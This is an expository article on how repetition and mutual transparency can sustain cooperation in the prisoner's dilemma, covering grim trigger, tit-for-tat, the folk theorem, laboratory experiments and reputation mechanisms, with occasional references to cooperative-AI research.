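# Repetition and mutual transparency as two foundations for cooperation

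## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and what a remedy must supply

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. It is game theory's standard model of how self-interested parties fail to cooperate. A swap between two strangers has this form if each can keep his own goods and still hope to receive the other's.

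The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each of them freedom for testifying against the other. Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not betray each other in every round, although the theory seemed to predict that they would. John Nash, who commented on a draft of the report, replied that this was no evidence about what would be rational in a single meeting, because a hundred meetings make a different game.

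Two ways out of the dilemma have a developed theory. One, which Nash's remark points to, is to let the players meet again. The other is to let each player's decision procedure read the other's before either acts. Neither changes how selfish the players are. The way a single meeting goes wrong shows what both remedies must supply.

### The payoff table

Two players, Row and Column, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Row's payoff is listed first in each cell. The payoffs come from Block and Levine (2012), *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*.

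| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Row defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have names: the temptation T = 6 for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R = 5 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection, and the "sucker's payoff" S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S give a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are meant to include everything a player cares about, so if Row would feel guilty about exploiting Column, the 6 already includes that.

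If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. If Column defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row should therefore defect whatever Column does. Defection *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff against every action open to the other player. The table is symmetric, so Column should defect too, and they get 1 each when they could have had 5 each by cooperating. To reason this way, each player has to know their own payoffs, but doesn't need to know the other's or even believe that the other is rational.

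Dominance is enough to solve this game, but most games have no dominant action and are usually analyzed using equilibrium. A strategy is a single action or a random mixture of actions, and a *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 5 to 6 by defecting. Nor is an outcome where only one player defects, because the other could move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. No equilibrium involves random mixtures, because a player who cooperates with some probability would earn more by always defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the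 only Nash equilibrium.

With these payoffs, cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5, whatever the other player does. Applying this rule from a starting payoff of 1 each produces all four cells of the table. Each player therefore gains 1 by defecting and deprives the other of 5.

### Which payoffs are within reach

If the single meeting yields only 1 each, it is natural to ask what a better arrangement could yield. Three definitions fix the limits.

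A pair of payoffs is *feasible* if some way of playing the game produces it on average. The pair (5, 5) is feasible because mutual cooperation yields it. The pair (3, 3) is also feasible, because if each player tosses a coin to decide, all four cells are equally likely and each player averages 3. If Column always cooperates and Row cooperates half the time, Row averages 5.5 and Column averages 2.5, so (5.5, 2.5) is feasible too. The pair (6, 6) is not feasible, because the two payoffs in a cell never add up to more than 10.

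Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, distinguish payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently from those that require a shared random signal. The distinction makes no difference in the table above, but it does in other games. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. If they meet, each gets 2 at their own favourite place and 1 at the other's. If they miss each other, both get nothing. If they toss one coin that both can see, they average 1.5 each. If each tosses a private coin instead, they will sometimes miss each other, and no pair of private coins gives both of them 1.5.

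The *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. If Column cooperates with probability x, Row's best response is to defect, which earns her 1 + 5x on average. Column minimizes this by never cooperating, which leaves her with 1. The minimax payoff is therefore 1 for each player. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is both the worst Column can do to Row and in his own interest. In many other games, punishing someone lowers the punisher's own payoff, so he may not go through with it.

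Payoffs are *individually rational* if each player gets at least the minimax payoff. The cell (6, 0) is feasible but fails this condition, since Column could secure 1 by defecting. The pair (5.5, 2.5) meets it. The pair (5.8, 1) just barely meets it, and results if Column always cooperates and Row cooperates one time in five.

These definitions matter because of the folk theorems, which state that every feasible and individually rational payoff pair, or nearly every one, can be an equilibrium outcome once the game has been extended in the right way. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the lower limit on a player's payoff as what she would get "if everyone else conspired to make her miserable". The possible equilibrium outcomes include (5, 5), but also outcomes close to (5.8, 1). A remedy for the dilemma therefore makes cooperation possible but does not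 by itself guarantee that it will happen or be fair.

### What is missing

Row's argument for defecting compares her two options while holding Column's action fixed. This is valid in a single simultaneous meeting because nothing she does can change what he does. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) likewise write in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that players have no reason to cooperate when they know their choice will not affect their opponent's.

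The table shows how much influence would be enough. Let a be the probability that Column cooperates if Row cooperates, and b the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Then Row can expect

- 5a from cooperating, and
- 6b + 1(1 − b) = 1 + 5b from defecting.

Cooperation gives Row a higher expected payoff when a − b is greater than 1/5. If Column's action does not depend on hers, a equals b and defection is ahead by exactly 1, however likely he is to cooperate, which is the dominance argument again. But if her cooperation raises the chance of his by more than 20 percentage points, a perfectly selfish Row should cooperate. The threshold is low because cooperating gives the other player 5 and lowers her own payoff by only 1.

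The word "depends" is ambiguous if Column is an exact copy of Row, so that the two are bound to choose alike. Then a is close to 1 and b close to 0, and the formula seems to recommend cooperation even in a single meeting. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. Evidential decision theory favours cooperating, because it judges an action by how well off one can expect to be given that one takes it. Causal decision theory favours defecting, because it counts only what an action brings about, and Row's choice does not bring about her copy's. Repetition and transparency do not require settling this dispute, because in both the other player's response is caused by something he has observed, and the two theories then agree.

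### Why letting one player respond is not enough

The dilemma remains even if the players move one after the other, so that Column can see what Row has done before responding. David Hume described such a case long before game theory existed. Two farmers have corn that ripens on different days, and each could use the other's help with the harvest, but neither helps and both lose part of their crop.

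Suppose Row moves first and cooperates. Under the payoffs in the table, Column then gets 5 by cooperating or 6 by defecting, so he defects and Row gets 0. If Row defects, Column gets 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so he defects too and Row gets 1. Row can foresee this, so she defects. Column can make his action depend on hers, but when his turn comes he has no reason to.

Column needs a way to bind himself in advance. A *commitment* binds one's own future choice, and Dafoe and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, distinguish two kinds of device that can secure it. A "soft" device changes the incentives, for instance by penalizing backing out, while a "hard" one removes options, as when an invader burns his own boats. They also distinguish unconditional commitments from those that depend on what others do, and this second distinction is the one that matters for the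 prisoner's dilemma. If Column binds himself to cooperate no matter what, Row defects and gets 6. If he binds himself to cooperate if and only if Row does, she can choose between 5 and 1, so she cooperates. Column also gets 5, instead of the 1 he would have had without the commitment. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea that a player may profit from tying his choice to another's back at least to Thomas Schelling in 1956, and credits Nigel Howard with first applying it to the prisoner's dilemma, in a 1971 book.

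Row must also know about the commitment before she acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which Column picks a rule for answering Row's move, such as "imitate her" or "always defect", while Row picks her move without seeing his rule. The only equilibrium is again mutual defection. Column's choice of rule can't influence Row's move because she doesn't see it, and if she were going to cooperate, he would get 6 from "always defect" but only 5 from "imitate her". Row can work this out, so she defects too.

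A remedy that doesn't change the players' motives must therefore make one player's action depend on the other's conduct strongly enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. The responding player must either want to carry out the response when the time comes or be unable to avoid it, and the other player must be able to count on this beforehand.

### Two remedies, and some that work differently

Several familiar proposals either change the game in another way or fail to change it enough.

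One could change what the players want. If Row valued each unit of Column's payoff at more than a fifth of a unit of her own, she would cooperate whatever he did. But the table would then no longer describe her preferences, so she would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a practical objection in *CoopEval*. One can prompt or train a language model to be more considerate, but this works only as long as the people who deploy it choose to do so.

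An enforceable contract, by contrast, changes the payoffs from outside. Suppose a court makes anyone who defects against a cooperator pay the victim 2. The defector's 6 becomes 4 and the victim's 0 becomes 2, so cooperation is now the dominant action. This works where there is a court, but game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma "non-cooperative" because they assume that the players cannot make binding agreements.

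Talking alone does not solve the problem. Row can promise to cooperate, but she faces no penalty for breaking the promise, and even if Column believes her, he still prefers the 6 he gets by defecting to the 5 he gets by cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues point out that neither player lacks any information that a conversation could supply. Private recommendations from a trusted adviser do not help either, because a player told to cooperate gains by defecting.

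Repetition and transparency both supply the missing dependence. In a repeated game, Column's later actions depend on Row's past ones. If she defects today, he can defect tomorrow, so she weighs the 1 she gains now against what she could lose later. Neither player has to be bound to a strategy, provided that they choose strategies under which punishing a defection is in the punisher's own interest when the time comes. Under mutual transparency, Column's present action depends on Row's decision procedure. If his procedure can read hers and finds that it would exploit him, it defects in that same meeting, and she never gets the 6. Transparency does require binding, because Row could otherwise form a cooperative intention, let Column see it, and then act differently. Column has to inspect whatever actually makes the choice, such as a computer program to which Row has handed over the decision.

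Block and Levine treat repetition and transparency as two sources of information about an opponent: what he has done before, and direct signs of what he means to do, such as a poker player's expression or a suspect's answers under questioning. The threat of later punishment deters only a player who expects to play again and cares enough about the future. Inspection can deter in a single meeting, but only if it is accurate enough and the player actually uses the inspected procedure to choose his action.

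## How repetition sustains cooperation: discounting, triggers and the folk theorem

The theory of repeated games starts by measuring how much later rounds matter to a player.

In an *infinitely repeated game*, the same players play the base game round after round, and before each round they see everything that was done in earlier rounds. A strategy in this game is a plan that gives an action for every possible history of play, including histories that arise only if somebody departs from the plan. Two examples are "always defect" and "cooperate until Column defects, then defect for ever".

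### The discount factor

The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to this one. If Row's payoffs are u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, she values the whole stream at

u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

A payoff of 5 in every round has a discounted sum of 5/(1 − δ). Multiplying such sums by (1 − δ) turns them into weighted averages on the same scale as the payoff table. Mutual cooperation in every round is then worth 5, whatever δ is.

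δ can represent impatience, with Row caring less about tomorrow than about today. It can also represent the probability that the game continues. Suppose Row is perfectly patient, but after each round, another follows only with probability δ. She is certain to play the first round, plays the second with probability δ and the third with probability δ², so her expected total is the sum above. Both readings can apply at once. If she gives the next round a weight of 0.9 provided that it takes place, and it takes place with probability 0.8, her δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

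On the second reading, the game almost surely ends at some point, after 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds at δ = 0.5 and ten at δ = 0.9. It still counts as "infinite" because the players are never in a round they know to be the last. Experimenters rely on the equivalence between the two readings because they can set the probability of a further round but not a volunteer's patience. The equivalence requires that people care only about their expected total and not about its risk, as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) point out in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*.

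### Grim trigger

Suppose that both players use *grim trigger*: each cooperates until the other defects once, and then defects for ever. If Row goes along with this, she gets R = 5 in every round. If she defects, she gets T = 6 once, and from then on the best she can do against a permanent defector is P = 1. In weighted averages, cooperation is at least as good when

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or equivalently δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

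For the table, this threshold is (6 − 5)/(6 − 1) = 1/5. At δ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, so Row cooperates. At δ = 0.1, defecting is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so she defects. Waiting until a later round to defect does not change the comparison, because after any number of cooperative rounds the remaining game is the same as it was at the start.

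The single-meeting calculation also gave 1/5, as the amount by which Row's cooperation had to raise the probability of Column's. The figures match because the discount factor δ measures how much influence repetition gives Row over Column's conduct. If Row defects against grim trigger, she faces a cooperator in one round, which has weight 1 − δ in her average, and a defector in all the others, which together have weight δ. If she cooperates, she faces a cooperator in every round. Her choice therefore changes Column's conduct in rounds with a total weight of exactly δ.

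The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the condition because neither player expects to receive it. It will matter again once Row is unsure what Column will do.

The definition has a problem, which *Repeated Games* (Ray 2006) leaves as an exercise. Suppose Row defects by mistake while Column cooperates. Column will now defect for ever. But because he has not defected yet, under her own plan Row should cooperate in the next round. She would not do so, because she would get 0 instead of the 1 she could get by defecting. The definition can be fixed by having both players defect for ever after either one defects. This changes nothing on the path of play, and the threshold for the table is still 1/5.

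### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Grim trigger punishes a defection in every later round. A player using *tit-for-tat* instead cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action, so a defector who goes back to cooperating is punished for only one round. With the payoffs in the table, that can still be enough to deter defection. If Row defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again, she gets 6 and then 0 instead of 5 and then 5. She gains 1 now and loses 5 in the next round, so defecting is unprofitable when δ is above 1/5, the same threshold as before.

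With other payoffs, tit-for-tat's milder punishment can be too weak to sustain cooperation. Take T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, the payoffs in an experiment described below. Grim trigger sustains cooperation if δ is at least 0.5. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once gains 45 now and loses 60 in the next round, so cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.75.

Tit-for-tat has another weakness. If Column defects once by mistake and both players stick to the strategy, they then take turns defecting for ever, starting with Row. Row's average payoff in the original table would be 6/(1 + δ), or about 3.2 at δ = 0.9. If she overlooked the defection, she would get 5. At any δ above 1/5 she would therefore rather forgive than carry out the threat to retaliate.

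The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous around 1980 by inviting people to submit strategies and playing them against one another. Fourteen game theorists took part in his first tournament, which had a finite number of rounds. The second drew 62 entries, some from readers of personal computer magazines, and used a continuation probability of 0.99654, or about 289 rounds on average. Tit-for-tat did particularly well. An equilibrium calculation shows only how a strategy fares against its intended counterpart, whereas a tournament tests it against whatever strategies other people submit. A player using tit-for-tat can never finish a match ahead of her opponent, because she defects only in reply to a defection. She scores well overall by reaching mutual cooperation with many opponents and losing little to the rest.

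But a strategy's score depends on which other strategies enter, so the tournaments did not establish a best strategy for the repeated dilemma. They also did not show how people usually play. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that a strategy can be successful without being popular.

### The folk theorem

The *folk theorem* got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it. In the version for repeated games, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than their minimax payoff is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium if the players are patient enough, meaning that δ is close enough to 1.

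Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a short proof in which the players choose actions that produce the target payoffs and repeat them. If one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff for ever. Let v be the player's target payoff, m the minimax payoff and b the highest payoff from a single deviation. Deviating is worth at most (1 − δ)b + δm. As δ approaches 1, this falls towards m, which is less than v, so a patient enough player keeps to the target actions. The condition for grim trigger is the special case v = 5, b = 6, m = 1.

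Some targets require the players to rotate among several combinations of actions. The pair (5.5, 2.5), for example, results if Column always cooperates while Row cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. Any departure leads to permanent mutual defection. In even rounds Column gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting, but he still cooperates if δ is at least 1/4, because he gets 5 in the next round. He has more reason to defect in odd rounds, when he could take 6 instead of 5 just before his turn to be exploited. Staying on the path is then worth 5/(1 + δ) to him and defecting is worth 6 − 5δ, so he stays only if δ is at least about 0.56. The player who gets the worse of an unequal bargain therefore needs more patience, but with enough patience the unequal bargain is an equilibrium, just as the equal one is. Kovarik and colleagues also warn that players can use grim trigger to extort unfair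 terms.

A player can secure her minimax payoff in every round, so no equilibrium can give her less. The theorem therefore describes almost exactly what repetition can sustain. But permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ, and Ray remarks that in accounting for cooperation "we end up explaining too much".

### Why punishers must be willing to punish

The punishment in this proof may be an empty threat if carrying it out would hurt the punishers. A Nash equilibrium requires only that nobody gain by deviating when everyone expects the punishment to follow, even if the punishers would not go through with it. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* also requires each player's plan to be a best response to the others' after every possible history, including one with a deviation.

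In the prisoner's dilemma the difficulty hardly arises, because the punishment is the equilibrium of the base game. Players can make a similar threat in any game that has a Nash equilibrium. Friedman (1971) showed in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than such an equilibrium, by threatening to return to it permanently. In the prisoner's dilemma this result covers all the payoffs in the folk theorem, since mutual defection gives each player the minimax payoff.

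In many other games, the base-game equilibrium gives players more than their minimax payoffs, so they may want a harsher threat than a return to that equilibrium. Ray illustrates this with an example adapted from work by the economist Dilip Abreu. In a small market, firms A and B each choose a low, medium or high output. A's profit is listed first.

| | B low | B medium | B high |
|---|---|---|---|
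| **A low** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| **A medium** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| **A high** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The firms would like to keep output low and earn 10 each, but either could earn 15 in one round by switching to medium. The only equilibrium of the base game gives them 7 each, and the threat of returning to it forever deters a switch if the discount factor δ is at least 5/8. A firm can hold its rival to a still lower payoff, the minimax of 0, by producing a high output.

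Suppose that after any deviation both firms produce a high output for one round, lose 15 each, and then go back to low output. If either firm refuses to take part, the punishment starts again. A firm that complies loses 15 and then earns 10 in every later round, which is worth 25δ − 15 on average. A firm that refuses gets at most 0 this round and faces the same punishment in the next. Complying is better when 25δ − 15 is positive, so the scheme works from δ = 3/5, slightly below the 5/8 that Friedman's threat requires. Each firm accepts the loss because it can't return to earning 10 a round without it. Punishments tailored to whichever firm deviated work at still lower values, down to δ = 8/15.

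Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a scheme of this type always works for two players. After a deviation, each player holds the other to the minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then they return to the target path. Any further deviation restarts the punishment. The punishment has to last long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but not so long that a player would rather accept the minimax payoff forever than complete it.

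Earlier proofs, by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley and by Ariel Rubinstein, assumed that players do not discount the future. In these proofs, punishers comply because anyone who shirks is punished in turn, as is anyone who shirks that second punishment, and so on. With discounting, this can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which a punisher loses 2 in each round while holding the victim to 0, so each punishment in the sequence must be more severe than the one it enforces. Lengthening a punishment eventually adds little to its severity, because a discounting player gives almost no weight to rounds in the distant future.

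Subgame perfection rules out threats that a player would abandon on her own, but not threats that both players would agree to abandon. Two firms about to lose 15 each, or two players locked into mutual defection, could both gain by agreeing to drop the punishment and cooperate again. If they foresee this, the threat may not deter either of them. A punishment that leaves the punisher better off than the offender is less exposed to this objection than one that hurts both.

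#### Three or more players

With three players there may be no set of actions that holds all of them to their minimax payoffs at once, so the group has to punish one culprit at a time. Fudenberg and Maskin do this in three phases. The players follow the target path until someone deviates. The others then hold the culprit to the minimax payoff for long enough to cancel the gain from deviating. Finally, everyone moves to a new path on which each punisher gets a little more than they would have as the culprit. A player who fails to carry out the punishment becomes the next culprit and loses this reward.

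The scheme requires that the group can reward the punishers without also rewarding the culprit, which is impossible in some games. Suppose that three players each choose between two actions, and that all of them get 1 if they all choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Because the players always receive the same payoff, the group can't punish one player without punishing the others. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4 each, however patient they are. In any round, there are at least two players who each choose the same action with probability 1/2 or more, and the third can get at least 1/4 in that round by choosing it too. If x is the lowest equilibrium payoff, it must therefore be at least (1 − δ)/4 + δx, so x is at least 1/4.

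Fudenberg and Maskin excluded such cases by requiring the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, so that each player's payoff can be adjusted separately. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, found that a weaker condition is enough: no two players may have equivalent interests, that is, payoffs that differ only by rescaling. They showed that the theorem fails without this condition for a large class of games.

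### What repetition requires

All of these results assume that players see each other's past actions accurately. Noise weakens the threat, since a defection may go unpunished, or a player may be punished for one that never happened. Row must also meet Column again and recognise him, or her record must reach the next player she meets.

Row cooperates only if defecting would lose her more in later rounds than it gains her now, and the threshold of 1/5 assumes that the stakes never change. After a defection she loses 4 in each later round, which has a present value of 4δ/(1 − δ), or 4 at δ = 0.5 and 36 at δ = 0.9. Suppose that in one exceptional round she could get 30 by defecting instead of the usual 6, which is 25 more than she would get by cooperating. At δ = 0.9 she would still cooperate, but at δ = 0.5 she would defect, even though 0.5 is well above the usual threshold.

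The players must not know which round is the last, because in a prisoner's dilemma of known length the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round. They must also expect the same equilibrium. If Row thinks Column will always defect, she should defect too, whatever the value of δ.

### How people play

The first experiments with a random ending gave the theory only modest support. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan reported in 1978 that players cooperated on 19% of first moves when the probability of another round was 0.105, and on 36% when it was 0.895. But the volunteers played only one repeated game under each condition, against an opponent whose strategy they did not know.

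Later experimenters let people play many repeated games in a row, usually with a new partner each time. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 such papers, with 2,415 participants, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. They used these data to estimate how people would behave with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs as they gained experience. In the first game, raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62%. By the fifteenth game, the increase is from 20% to 81%. People evidently need practice before the prospect of future rounds has its full effect on them. About 73% of the participants came from papers that Dal Bó, Fréchette or both co-wrote, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

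When the continuation probability was too low for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, the share of cooperative opening moves fell from 34% in the first game to 17% in the fifteenth. When it was high enough, the share stayed close to half, at 51% in the first game and 53% in the fifteenth. A continuation probability above the equilibrium threshold thus seems close to necessary for lasting cooperation, but it is far from sufficient.

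Much of the remaining variation comes from uncertainty about the partner, which makes the sucker's payoff matter again. Suppose Row thinks that Column is equally likely to use grim trigger or to defect always. With the payoffs in the table, she should cooperate only if δ is at least 1/3, rather than 1/5. At δ = 0.25 she should cooperate only if she thinks Column is at least 75% likely to be using grim trigger, while at δ = 0.9 a probability of about 3% is enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where the required probability was low. In one set of experiments cooperation was an equilibrium, but a cooperator who met a defector lost eight times as much as mutual cooperation would have gained, and very few people cooperated.

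Experience with earlier partners also changes what people expect. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had, and about 6 points more likely if the previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of 5. Chance events early on can therefore lead otherwise similar groups to develop different habits.

Most participants punished defection. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for the majority of strategies in 15 of the 17 experimental conditions where researchers had estimated participants' strategies or asked for them directly. Unconditional cooperation was usually rare. The popularity of tit-for-tat fits poorly with the stricter theory, which requires threats to be credible, because retaliating under tit-for-tat is often against the punisher's interest. People seem to cooperate under the threat of punishment,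 as the folk theorem requires, without checking that every threat is credible.

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the uncertainty about the partner. They had 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, play 24 repeated games against a computer program that used grim trigger. The students knew this, had passed a quiz on it, and could see the program's next move before choosing their own. The payoffs were the 120, 75, 30 and 15 mentioned above, so the best policy was to cooperate throughout if the continuation probability was above 0.5 and to defect throughout if it was below. Each student played four games at each of six probabilities from 0.1 to 0.7.

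Cooperation with the program in the first round rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. For pairs of people at the same two probabilities, estimates from the pooled data are 46% and 56% for beginners, and 16% and 63% after 25 games. The sharper response to the program suggests that doubts about the partner hold back cooperation between people. The comparison is imperfect because each student faced all six probabilities, which may have drawn more attention to the differences.

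Even so, only two of the 100 students followed the best policy in every game, and only 65% of all choices matched it. About 52% of the students went back to cooperating at least once after defecting, although the program was certain to defect from then on. Students with higher scores on a test of cognitive reflection made this mistake less often. Others cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently trying to guess the final round and collect the 120 just before the game ended. Duffy and colleagues call this "sniping" and compare it to the gambler's fallacy, because the chance of another round was the same however long a game had lasted.

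## Reputation: cooperation when partners change

Two traders in a large market may deal with each other once and not meet again for years. Suppose that 1,000 players pair off at random in each round to play the prisoner's dilemma, and that only the victim of a defection punishes it. Row meets any given partner once in 999 rounds on average. If she defects against one of them, she gains 1 now and loses 4 each time they meet again, so the threat of punishment deters her only if 4δ/(1 − δ) is at least 999. δ must therefore be at least about 0.996, whereas 1/5 was enough with a single permanent partner.

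Cooperation requires much less patience if strangers punish defectors on the victim's behalf. Biologists call it *indirect reciprocity* when a third party rewards someone for helping or punishes them for cheating. The strangers have to find out about the defection and want to act on it. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, prove that everyone defects at every opportunity, however patient they are, if no two players ever meet twice and nothing a player does can affect her future partners, even indirectly.

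### Contagion: punishment without records

In a finite population, strangers can punish a defection without knowing who committed it. Michihiro Kandori showed this in 1992 for players who cannot recognise one another and see only what happens in their own meetings. Each player cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. The victim's later partners do the same, so defection spreads through the population until it reaches the original offender. Wolitzky's survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) describes these "contagion strategies" as grim trigger adapted to anonymous meetings.

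With four players and the payoffs in the table, suppose Row defects in the first round and keeps defecting. In the second round, there is a 2/3 probability that she and her victim each meet one of the two remaining cooperators, after which nobody cooperates. Otherwise they meet each other, and the other two cooperate for at least one more round. With these possible delays, the threat deters Row if δ is at least about 0.38.

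In a population of 1,000, the share of players still cooperating is roughly the square of the share one round earlier, because a player keeps cooperating only if neither she nor her partner has already switched to defecting. The share is 99.8% after Row's first defection, about 60% eight rounds later, and below 2% after three more. The threshold for δ is then about 0.84, far below the 0.996 needed when only victims punish. It rises slowly with population size because defection spreads exponentially at first.

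However, a victim may not want to spread the punishment. In the four-player example, a victim who cooperates for one more round gives up 1 but may keep another player cooperating a little longer, which is worth 10/9 to him on average in the next round. If his δ is above 0.9, he would rather keep cooperating than start defecting. Glenn Ellison solved the problem in 1994 by making the punishment milder, for instance by having everyone return to cooperation whenever a public random signal occurs. If the punishment is only just severe enough to deter a first defection, a player who already faces other defectors prefers to defect too. The restarts also allow cooperation to recover from rare mistakes.

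Contagion works much less well when some people always defect. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that if each player has even a small independent chance of being a permanent defector, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous population stay close to those of mutual defection, whatever the value of δ. If 1,000 players already include about ten permanent defectors, an eleventh makes little difference to how the others behave, so Row can become one with almost no consequence. Recognising each other does not help players much if any given pair rarely meets. Wolitzky concludes that large groups need richer information, which they could get from gossip if partners told each other what they knew about everyone else.

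### Public records

Suppose instead that everyone can look up a public record. All players start in good standing, and players in good standing cooperate with one another. Anyone who defects against a partner in good standing permanently loses her good standing, and from then on everybody defects against her without losing their own. Row therefore faces the same choice as against grim trigger, between 5 in every round and 6 once followed by 1 in every later round, so she cooperates if δ is at least 1/5. The size of the population no longer matters, because Row is punished the next time she deals with anybody, even if she doesn't meet the same person again.

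Milgrom and colleagues prove a similar result for a milder rule, under which an offender regains her standing by cooperating once while her next partner defects. Row's gain and loss are the same as against tit-for-tat, so the threshold is again 1/5. Her next partner gets 6 for punishing her, so the partner needs no other incentive to do it.

Real records have gaps. Suppose that under the first rule a defection enters the record only with probability ρ, and that an unrecorded one has no consequences. Row still gains 1 by defecting, but she now loses 4 in every later round only with probability ρ. The condition becomes

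4ρδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or equivalently δ ≥ 1/(1 + 4ρ).

δ must be at least 1/3 if half of all defections enter the record, 0.71 if one in ten does, and 0.96 if one in a hundred does. Enough patience can make up for any share of unrecorded defections short of all of them, because an offender permanently loses her good standing after a single recorded defection.

Patience cannot always make up for partners who do not know the record. Suppose the record includes every defection, but each later partner knows Row's record only with a certain probability and cooperates when unaware of it. After losing her standing, Row gets 1 from partners who know her record and 6 from those who don't. The rule deters her from defecting only if δ multiplied by the probability that a partner knows her record is at least 1/5. If fewer than one partner in five knows it, she defects however patient she is.

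*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) reaches the same limit in a model where successful strategies spread by leaving more offspring. In each encounter, a donor can give a recipient a benefit at a smaller cost to itself. Players who help only those who helped others last time can hold out against defectors only if the probability of knowing the recipient's reputation exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. In the payoff table, cooperation costs 1 and gives the other player 5, so this probability must exceed 1/5. The game must also last more than 1.5 rounds on average if players know everyone's reputation, and more than 9 if they know only a quarter of them.

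In their simulations, cooperation was harder to sustain in large groups. When about ten onlookers saw each encounter, cooperative strategies averaged 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

### Punishers who lose their own good name

The record in these simulations was an *image score*. It started at 0, rose by 1 whenever a player helped someone and fell by 1 whenever she refused. A player's strategy was a threshold, the lowest score at which she would help a recipient. In one run with 100 players, who had two or three encounters each per generation, every player had a threshold of 0 after 166 generations, so they all helped anyone with at least as many helpful acts as refusals.

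An image score does not distinguish a player who refuses to help a cheat from one who refuses to help an honest person, so punishers damage their own reputations. In the payoff table, cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 1 whatever her partner does. She will therefore cooperate with everyone, including cheats, if a good record is worth more than 1 to her, and defect against everyone if it is worth less. She is willing to treat cheats and honest partners differently only if it is worth exactly 1, and then she is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Wolitzky reports that equilibria based on this kind of indifference exist but are fragile.

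Players could avoid this problem if they were able to refuse to deal. Nobody wants to refuse a partner who is about to cooperate, so players would not use refusals to cheat, and the record could treat refusals as harmless. If players can punish only by defecting, the record must also show what the partner did. Under one simple rule, a player stays in good standing as long as each of her meetings ended with both players cooperating or both defecting. If Row meets an offender who is going to defect, she then keeps her standing by defecting and loses it by cooperating. This rule supports cooperation among patient players, and Wolitzky notes that it still does so if players make rare mistakes.

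The rule also deals with players who don't give up any of their own payoff to punish those who fail to cooperate, such as players who always cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues, who also test reputation among language models, call them second-order free riders. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, players who always cooperated repeatedly undid cooperation. They did as well as the more selective players while there were no defectors, so their numbers could grow by chance, and defectors then returned to exploit them.

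But the simple rule also penalizes victims. If Column unexpectedly defects against Row while she cooperates, both lose their standing. To avoid this, the record has to include the partner's standing as well as his action. In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found eight rules of this more general type that keep cooperation stable, now known as the "leading eight".

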